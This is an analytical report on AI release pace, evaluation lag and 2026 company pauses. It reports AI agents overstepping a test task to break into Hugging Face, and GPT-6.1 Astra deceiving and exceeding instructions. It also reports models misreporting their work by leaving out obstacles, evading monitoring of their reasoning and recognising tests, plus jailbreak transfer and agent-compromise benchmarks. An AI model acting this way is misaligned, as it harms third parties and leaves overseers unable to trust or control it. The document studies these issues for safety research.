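METR usually published before the successor arrived, and it took less time with the later models. Its publications differ in depth. The one on Opus 4.5 is a single measurement with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, while the one on Opus 4.6 reviews Anthropic's own report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. METR also concentrates on a few risks, such as AI that automates AI research or escapes human control, so its dates don't show how soon others studied misuse in biology or effects on users.

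The list also leaves out the models that METR didn't report on. Between METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released eight flagships, and only Claude Opus 4.6 has an entry of its own in the list. METR measured some of them in other ways, but it was falling behind. It mentioned in its announcement, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, that it was still working through other recent models.

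METR has since tried to depend less on the release schedule. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models. These have also lagged behind releases. METR published its assessment for February and March 2026 on 19 May, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. But an assessment of a company's monitoring and safeguards probably stays relevant for longer than one of a single model. METR can also see models early if a company agrees, as Anthropic did for its study in autumn 2026.

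### The age of models in published research

Most researchers get no early access to models and publish more slowly than METR. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications and found that the newest model named in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. A developer releasing a flagship every 67 days would have released four more by then. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review.

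Journals are therefore slower, but preprints can also rely on old models. Three preprints from 15 July 2026 used models between 455 and 722 days old. Only three of the 40 publications clearly extended an original evaluation to a newer model. Only seven identified the exact model version they had used, so in most cases another researcher couldn't be sure of testing the same one.

Medicine has a much larger sample. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 5,775 studies and measures the lag between the release of the newest model family a study names and the study's publication. By the second quarter of 2026, the average lag had reached 6.08 quarters, about a year and a half. The median randomised trial evaluated a 21-month-old model, while the median preprint used a three-month-old one. Trials have to recruit and follow patients or doctors, usually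 with the model fixed at the start. A developer on the present schedule releases about nine flagships in 21 months.

The lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if medical researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023 instead of switching to newer models. The measure may exaggerate how old the models are, because it counts from the release of a model's family even when a study used a more recent version.

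*Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) separates the delay before testing from the delay before publication. It covers 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, and compares each tested model with the best one available on the day of the test. The median gap was 3.52 ECI points, or about three months of progress at the rate since September 2024 and seven months at the slower rate before then. This suggests that academics usually test models that are only moderately behind the best available, and that much of the remaining delay before publication comes from analysis, writing and peer review.

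This result is based on the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an ECI score. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras could read in full gave a date. Researchers careful enough to give one may also have chosen newer models, in which case the typical gap is larger than this result. Even a paper with a test date can be hard to interpret, because only about a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

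### How soon customers switch

Studying an old model is most useful while people still depend on it. The best recent figures on how long they do come from Vercel, an American cloud company whose AI Gateway connects developers' software to many AI providers. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel's November 2026 finding that use of a model peaks within four weeks of release and has a half-life of about six weeks. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that three in four teams had moved to another model within a month of the peak. Four in five switched to a newer version, and six in ten changed developer.

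If a model's use peaks four weeks after release and then halves every six weeks, one can estimate how much of that peak use remains when a successor or a study appears.

| Days since release | What typically happens around then | Use as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | The developer releases its next flagship | 52% |
| 281 | A paper about the model appears (median of the 40 publications) | 1.5% |
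| 395 | A journal article about it appears (median of the 25) | 0.2% |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too low because some customers keep an old model for years once their software works with it. After five months, the same calculation gives 13%, which is within the range Tunguz found. Clubic also points out that Vercel's customers aren't typical. They chose a service that makes switching easy, and a hospital or a bank may take months to approve a new model.

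Customers sometimes leave a model before its successor arrives. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 on Vercel's service reduced their use of it in August 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5.1. They most often moved to Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token.

New models also reach heavy use quickly. GPT-6 Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models two days after Vercel added it. Claude Fable 5 took four days to reach 22% of Opus 4.8's request volume, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). For researchers studying how people use or misuse a model, the busiest period therefore starts within days of release and is mostly over after three or four months.

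### When the developer retires a model

Researchers lose access altogether when a developer switches a model off, and the timing varies widely. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API on 14 July 2025, 137 days after releasing it. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus until 5 January 2026, 672 days after its release and 228 days after Opus 4 replaced it. An article on GPT-4.5 that took the median 395 days to appear in a journal would have come out more than eight months after OpenAI removed the model from the API.

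Once a model is retired, researchers can't repeat an experiment that used it, even if the experiment was described perfectly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts the biomedical papers published after the commercial models they used were retired. A researcher who doubts one of these papers can only rerun the test on a successor, and a different result might come from the new model or from a mistake in the old study.

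Researchers can keep access to open-weight models permanently because anyone can download the trained parameters. METR studied two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, without DeepSeek's involvement and published its results 48 and 44 days after their respective releases. Anyone who saved a copy of the models can still repeat the work. But the best open-weight models usually trail the leading closed ones, so researchers who need permanent access often have to use a somewhat less capable model.

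## How much study time is left per step in capability?

A study that starts on the day a model comes out has usually fallen behind the frontier by the time it appears. How far behind depends on the length of the study (*L*), the developer's release interval (*T*) and the doubling time of the time horizon (*D*), all in days. When the study appears, the frontier has moved on by

releases = *L* ÷ *T*

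doublings = *L* ÷ *D*

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, if a developer releases a flagship every 180 days, a study that takes 90 days is half a release and 0.4 doublings behind the frontier when it is published, and the best models can do tasks about 1.3 times as long as the studied model can. With a release every 60 days and a doubling every 3.6 months, the pace reported for METR's November 2026 results, the study is one and a half releases and 0.8 doublings behind, and the tasks are 1.8 times as long.

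Fractional release counts are averages. If researchers start 90-day studies at random points in a 60-day release cycle, half the studies will end after one newer model has been released, and half after two.

The intervals of 180 and 60 days are only illustrative. The next table uses OpenAI's actual flagship intervals. For the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it uses the doubling time on METR's January suite, and for the period since, it uses the 3.6-month figure.

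| Period | *T* | *D* | Releases behind after 90 days | Doublings behind after 90 days | Average jump per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 219 days | 148 days | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 doublings |
| Since GPT-5 | 67 days | 110 days | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 doublings |

A 90-day study now ends more than three times as many releases behind as before, but only about a third more doublings behind. The number of releases also depends on which models one counts. On Segreto's broader list, OpenAI released a model every 35 days in early 2026, so the same study ends 2.6 releases behind, but still 0.8 doublings behind.

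Segreto argues that intelligence is compounding if intervals shrink while the jump per release holds steady. The jump is the interval divided by the doubling time (*T* ÷ *D*), so it holds steady only if both fall by the same proportion. OpenAI's interval fell by about 70% and the doubling time by about a quarter, so the jump shrank even though progress sped up.

### Studies of different lengths

At the present pace (*T* = 67, *D* = 110), the lag ranges from almost nothing to several generations' worth of progress.

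| Study | Length | Releases behind | Doublings behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of METR's time-horizon evaluations | about 14 days | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic, to publication | 85 days | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Median paper in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* | 281 days | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| A yearly report, just before the next edition | 365 days | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Median randomised trial in medicine | 21 months | 9.5 | 5.8 |

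The last rows assume that the current pace applied throughout. The horizon was probably doubling more slowly when the papers and trials in those samples began, so they were fewer doublings behind when they appeared than the rows show. Even so, Bengio and colleagues found a year too long to wait between reports in 2025. They published the first International AI Safety Report in January and an update in October. By then, the length of task that the best systems could complete had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August.

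Evaluators with early access can avoid the lag behind public models. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through the API over 10 business days before its release. Developers' internal models are still ahead. If a developer's internal models lead its public ones by *G* days, they are (*L* + *G*) ÷ *D* doublings ahead of the studied model. METR once assumed a lead of 60 days, which would put a 90-day study 1.4 doublings behind those models.

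### How reliable the doubling time is

The lag in doublings is only as reliable as *D*, but *D* is easier to estimate than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in *D* in either direction would put a 90-day study between 0.7 and 0.9 doublings behind. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, but this possible bias remains untested.

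The doubling time may be somewhat longer on real research work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Using METR's S-shaped curve with a steepness of 1, the 50% horizon grew from 0.9 to 2.6 hours based on the shorter tasks, and from 0.9 to 3.2 hours based on the longer ones. The horizon therefore doubled every 4.6 or 3.8 months, so a 90-day study would end 0.6 or 0.8 doublings behind.

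These estimates are rough. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in which tasks researchers delegate could explain part of the gain. Naam finds much slower growth and puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. If he is right, researchers have more study time for each doubling of what AI can reliably do at work.

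### Shorter intervals, faster progress, or both

The two rates can change separately. The next table starts from an invented developer with *T* = 180 and *D* = 210 and changes one or both.

| Case | *T* | *D* | Task length compared with the previous model | Releases behind after 90 days | Doublings behind after 90 days | Study time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 180 | 210 | 1.8 times | 0.5 | 0.4 | 210 days |
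| Shorter intervals, same rate | 60 | 210 | 1.2 times | 1.5 | 0.4 | 210 days |
| Same intervals, faster rate | 180 | 110 | 3.1 times | 0.5 | 0.8 | 110 days |
| Both | 60 | 110 | 1.5 times | 1.5 | 0.8 | 110 days |

If only the release interval shortens, researchers have just 60 days with each model, but the horizon takes three and a half releases to double, so they still have 210 days (3.5 × 60) per doubling. If only progress speeds up, they keep 180 days with each model, but each one brings almost twice as many doublings as before.

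In general, researchers have *T* days per release, and each release brings *T* ÷ *D* doublings. Dividing one by the other gives

study time per doubling = *T* ÷ (*T* ÷ *D*) = *D*

The release interval cancels out, so a developer that switches to smaller and more frequent releases doesn't reduce the study time per doubling.

By the same reasoning, study time per point on the ECI fell from 61 days to 26, because the best score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 a year since. This may help explain why the models tested in academic papers are falling further behind the best available. Across 12,668 papers, Gringras found that the median tested model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test, and that the gap was widening by about 4 points a year. He had to estimate the test date for most of these papers.

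Such a gap can grow even if academics haven't become slower. Someone who always tests nine-month-old models would have been 4.5 points behind at the old rate of progress and 10.5 at the new one. But a single change of pace would widen the gap only for the first nine months, so it can't explain continued widening. Many researchers also choose a cheaper model when a better one from the same family is available, which adds to the gap at any rate of progress.

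The doubling time could also keep falling. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, starting at 110 days, a 281-day study would end 3.2 doublings behind, instead of the 2.6 expected at a constant 110 days. METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

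### Whether findings carry over to the next model

The release interval cancels out only if what researchers learn about one model helps them study the next. Several studies have repeated the same safety test on successive models, with mixed results.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026) runs coding agents four times on each combination of task and harness and records whether the agent was compromised and caused harm in any run. Its matched comparisons can be used to calculate how many of the old model's failures remained in the new model.

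| Models | Combinations tested on both | Old model failed at least once | Successor also failed | Successor failed where the old model never did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | 812 | 698 | 388 (56%) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 719 | 403 | 176 (44%) | 7 |

Opus 4.8 was safe on 98% of these combinations where Opus 4.6 had been safe, but it failed on fewer than half of those where Opus 4.6 had failed. On the combinations where both the older and newer models failed, the share of failed runs dropped from 95% to 77% for Opus, but only from 94% to 89% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

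Good safety results for one model don't always hold for its successor, though. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke constraints less often in five families and more often in four. The clearest increases were 23 percentage points for xAI's Grok and 15 points for GPT, so a safety study of the earlier GPT model would have been too optimistic about the later one.

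Specific attacks carry over worst from one model generation to the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find varied prompts that drew harmful content from four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Prompts that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. The general types of weakness lasted longer. Cybercrime was the main weakness of the first three generations and nearly vanished in the fourth, while misinformation remained a problem. The third generation was more vulnerable than the second or the fourth in all three repetitions, but three are too few to establish the difference firmly.

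Researchers who skip models can miss such reversals. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (2026) measures the gap between how often a model writes working code and how often it writes secure code. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, comparing only the first and newest versions would show the gap narrowing, although it widened in between. The widening appeared when each model had 50 attempts at a problem but not when it had one, so testing every version just once per problem would also have missed it.

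OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. According to its system card, as quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. But the newer one was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. This makes the similar scores harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

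How long a finding lasts probably depends on what it is about. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* points out that a model's age does not show how durable a mechanism is. An explanation of why a kind of training leads models to hide their mistakes could hold for years, while a list of prompts that get past one model's safeguards may be useless after the next release.

### The cost of starting again with each model

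If some work has to be repeated for every model, the release interval matters after all. Suppose each release requires *C* days of checks that researchers can't reuse. The time left for new questions is then

time for new questions per doubling = *D* × (1 − *C* ÷ *T*)

With *D* = 110 and 30 days of checks per release, a team has 95 days per doubling for new questions if releases come every 219 days, and 61 days if they come every 67 days. If the checks take 14 days, it has 103 and 87 days. A team that covers both OpenAI and Anthropic gets a new flagship about every 33 days, so it would have only about 64 days even with 14-day checks.

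This supports part of Luisa Rodriguez's argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). She argues that faster iteration leaves less time to verify that each new model is safe before it helps build the next one. She is right about checks that must be repeated for every model, even if the rate of progress stays the same.

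Repeating a test is usually much quicker than inventing it, which keeps *C* small. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) ran the same 14 mental-health scenarios five times on each of three OpenAI models, 210 conversations in all. OpenAI had already deprecated two of the three models by the time of the study, but anyone with the scenarios can run them on the next model.

How long a test stays useful also depends on *D*. If the hardest useful task in a suite is four times as long as the best model's horizon, models will reach it after two doublings. That takes 14 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about seven months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

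### More researchers and work that can't be hurried

Several teams can divide a study between them, but some of it has to happen in order or takes a fixed amount of time. If *F* is that fixed part and *W* is the work that can be shared among *n* equal teams,

length of study = *F* + *W* ÷ *n*

Suppose a 90-day study has 30 fixed days and 60 days of work that teams can share. Two teams would finish in 60 days and six teams in 40. At the present pace, the lag would fall from 0.8 doublings to 0.5 with two teams and 0.4 with six. Adding more teams could not bring it below 0.3, because the 30 fixed days would remain.

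Most of the time METR spends on a time-horizon evaluation seems to be fixed. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff also have to set up access, use a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable agent software, restart runs that break and check the results. More computing power would shorten only some of these steps.

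METR also needs a month to time a skilled person doing a month-long task. It can do this before a model exists, if it correctly guesses which tasks will still be hard for that model. Researchers studying how months of use affect people have to wait for the model. At the present pace, a six-month study of users ends 1.6 doublings behind, however many researchers work on it.

For work that people can share, more staff can make up for a shorter doubling time. If *D* falls from seven months to 3.6, keeping the same amount of work per doubling takes 1.9 times as many researchers. OpenAI says its documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and staff who moved from other areas. That is close to the required 90% increase, but the figure covers only one company, and growth picked up significantly after the Hugging Face incident in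 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

AI can also shorten studies, though it probably speeds up some parts more than others. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so AI may speed up running a test far more than designing one. If AI halved the doubling time from 210 days to 105 but also doubled the speed of half the work in a 90-day study, the study would take 67.5 days but end 0.64 doublings behind instead of 0.43.

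### Uneven jumps

An average interval or doubling time also overstates the warning before a large jump. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. At one doubling every 110 days, the horizon would have grown by 0.7 doublings in that time, but METR's corrected estimates imply about 1.3. Researchers therefore had about 58 days per doubling, roughly half the average. Given how uncertain the estimate for Opus 4.6 is, Lee writes that we don't know whether the apparent acceleration around that time was real or a statistical artefact.

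The arrival of reasoning models is a clearer case, because the ECI gains were large compared with their margins of error. The record ECI score rose by one point every 33 days on average from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's o1-mini came 84 days after the previous record-holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored 6.6 points higher, a gain of one point every 13 days.

A 90-day study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that started on the day of its release would have ended on 18 September 2024, six days after o1-mini came out. By then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 6.6 points behind the best model, compared with the gap of about 1.5 points expected from the pace of the previous 18 months. A week earlier, it was still the best model in the world.

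## Do shorter intervals weaken the case for learning by releasing?

Shorter intervals weaken the case for learning by releasing when a developer releases the next model before dealing with the problems it found in the last one. They don't weaken it by themselves, because they make the capability gain from each release smaller. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work so that safety measures could catch up, but by the end of November neither release intervals nor the rate of progress had clearly changed.

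### OpenAI's argument for small steps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it expected AI to become generally smarter than people one day, which it called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and argued that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one. Releasing successively stronger models would give the public and governments time to understand the technology and write rules for it. Because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, OpenAI also preferred "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" to planning in advance.

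The argument depends on continuous progress, as OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If AGI arrived in one sudden leap, earlier models would be practice for it, and developers should treat even weak ones with great caution, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. If each system is only somewhat better than the last, what people learn from the current one can help make the next one safe. The Decoder remarked in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that this view also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy.

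Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still defended learning by releasing in November 2026. He told a New York Times conference that facing reality is the only known way to make AI safe, according to the Chinese news report *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (凤凰网, 2026).

OpenAI's case for learning by releasing has been conditional since at least 2023, when it said it would significantly change its plans if the risks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, and that safety had to improve faster relative to capability. It later added that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones.

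The best argument for short intervals is that they limit how far a developer can overshoot a dangerous level of capability. Suppose models improve by 14 ECI points a year, the recent pace, and a new kind of harm becomes possible at some unknown level. On average, the first release beyond that level exceeds it by half the gain between releases, which is 3.5 points if releases come every 180 days and 1.2 points if they come every 60. The developer then needs time to notice the harm and build a safeguard. The table shows how far the strongest unprotected model exceeds the dangerous level if releases continue in the meantime.

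| Time to notice and fix the problem | Release every 180 days | Release every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 150 days | 3.5 points | 5.8 points |

Frequent releases are much safer than infrequent ones when fixes are quick, but less safe when fixes take five months. If the developer holds its next release until the safeguard is ready, the right-hand column stays at 1.2 points in every row. Small steps therefore help most when the developer is willing to wait for fixes.

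The objection to short intervals is that learning doesn't speed up just because releases do. Frequent releases give researchers more models to observe but less time to act on each observation. OpenAI now accepts part of this objection. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, it wrote that it couldn't assume safety would keep pace with capability, and that stronger systems can be harder to monitor.

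### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings show how little time can pass between one danger level and the next. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may release a model rated High only once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

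| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first High rating | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High | 0 | First safeguards for this level |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | 28 | Extended them to a general-purpose model |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 77 | Strengthened them, without giving details |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 154 | Added detectors that read the model's internal activity, and covered more jailbreaks |
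| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out Critical for Astra | 183 | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 208 | Described the safeguards planned for release |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra released | 210 | Added stronger refusals and automatic stops for unauthorised actions |

The GPT-5.4 entry comes from a secondary summary by AI Productivity. Most of the other entries come from OpenAI's own posts, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

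OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch, but there is little sign that customers' use of one model taught it what to change in the next. GPT-5.4 came only 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI had probably planned to extend the safeguards anyway. GPT-5.6's better jailbreak coverage came from automated searches before release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, an improvement OpenAI credits to new training techniques. Astra's safeguards also take more account of earlier conversations, which may reflect how people had tried to misuse older models.

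The lesson that changed Astra most came from an accident inside the company. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test went beyond the task and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI then placed decoy targets around the hardest tasks from that test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs. Astra never did, though it may have recognised some of the tests as tests. OpenAI later used the same incident to design a safety test for GPT-6 Cyber, as Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

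OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, it had protected those products better than its own research. The company had also just had a warning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff began using a new long-running model, found unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, and lost access until the company had built better monitoring. OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

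It showed that use reveals problems that tests miss, but the users were OpenAI's own employees, so it doesn't show that a public release was necessary. OpenAI was also too slow to apply the lesson across the company. It admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring hadn't covered all training and test runs in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring only after the break-in, and doing so took about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

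The August pause is stronger evidence for the objection. OpenAI had published its rules for Critical models in December 2023 and had released four High-rated models since February. Even so, some of its work on Astra didn't meet the stricter controls when the warning came. OpenAI finished enough of those controls to release Astra 27 days later.

Progress on safeguards can also reverse. According to the system card, as quoted by Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well in testing than OpenAI wanted, so the company adjusted which risky requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI now has to apply what it learned from cybersecurity to a new kind of risk.

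### Three replies to the objection

Defenders of frequent releases can reply that real ability may be growing more slowly than benchmarks suggest, as the data on researchers' everyday tasks indicate. This reply is weaker for cybersecurity. OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on the benchmark ExploitBench might reflect questions the model had seen in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found two flaws nobody had reported. The July break-in had already shown that an agent could attack real systems.

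Many releases are cheaper variants, which often leave nothing new to learn about capability but can still leave something to learn about risk. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two November models, also has a Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI was selling it for less than Astra ten weeks after Astra became the first public model at that level. A variant like this gives researchers more chances to observe misuse, but it also needs strong safeguards from the first day.

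The frequency of such variants also affects testing. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that more frequent improvements need tests that can keep up, and that it was developing them. Automated tests suit this schedule, but nobody had written one for the kind of failure that occurred in July.

The most serious reply is that slower releases would only hide progress inside the companies. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff said the next models surpass every released one in maths, science and AI research but are harder to control, and that some may never reach the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risks.

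A delay also makes the capability gain at the next release larger if the internal models keep improving. At 14 points a year, the public would have to adjust to a gain of 5.8 points after 150 days, compared with 2.3 after 60. A developer that wants both small gains per release and time to fix problems has to slow its training as well as its releases.

### What the companies paused

Several of the pauses in 2026 did affect training.

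| Period in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos models | About four months, by its chief executive's account |
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks |
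| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| From September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until shortly before 17 November |
| From late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Never released |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

The August entry for Anthropic is from its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). By mid-November, OpenAI had resumed training with the models cut off from the internet (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects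 during a security drive (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer finding a problem and holding the release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI found these faults through testing, without any public use. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

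Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September for "an extra year or two" so that safety work could catch up. In a follow-up essay on 30 November he announced much smaller steps, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. It had transferred dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay.

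Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt. Fourteen days is about long enough for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would be enough for a short study but is about as long as the interval between flagship releases.

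Outsiders can't directly check the training delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic knew the original date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the article argues that there was some real delay.

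### Did anything slow down?

The flagship intervals hardly changed after July. The averages below come from the release dates, with Fable as Anthropic's flagship line from June onwards.

| Developer | Average interval before | Average interval since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67 days (GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol) | 66 days (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 64 days (Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5) | 77 days (Fable 5 to Fable 5.2) |

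Each "since" figure averages only two intervals, and all four intervals lie within the range of earlier ones, so Anthropic's apparent slowdown could easily be chance. In mid-August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed to have paused, but OpenAI released Astra 15 days later.

If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October as planned, the company's 75-day interval would have been two intervals of about 42 and 33 days. Withholding the model seems to have kept OpenAI's flagship schedule from speeding up, without making it slower than before.

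Google made no comparable pause. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The report is an opinionated repost, but it is consistent with the other evidence that Google's releases became more frequent that autumn.

Progress has not clearly slowed either. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, and that estimate included models the company finished during the months of the first pauses. According to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November, so OpenAI's pauses hadn't left it visibly behind.

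The measures couldn't have detected most of these pauses, though. At 14 points a year, stopping all progress for two weeks would lower scores by about 0.5 points and stopping for six weeks by about 1.6, both within the margin of error of about 3 points for a leading model. Epoch AI also changed its method during the autumn, which makes scores before and after the pauses harder to compare. A year's delay would be easy to see, because 14 points is nearly a whole generation of progress.

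Anthropic's pretraining delay is also too recent to affect releases until 2027, because a developer needs months to turn a new pretrained model into a product. Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which could affect intervals sooner. Its next flagship would normally arrive in mid-January, 67 days after Fable 5.2, so the hold will lengthen the interval only if it lasts beyond then.

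### Who opposed slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His view is consistent with learning by releasing, because it leaves each company free to stop when it finds a problem. But it depends on companies noticing the problem and accepting the commercial loss.

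Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with calls to slow down. Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Without government support, a general slowdown depends on companies acting voluntarily, and a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

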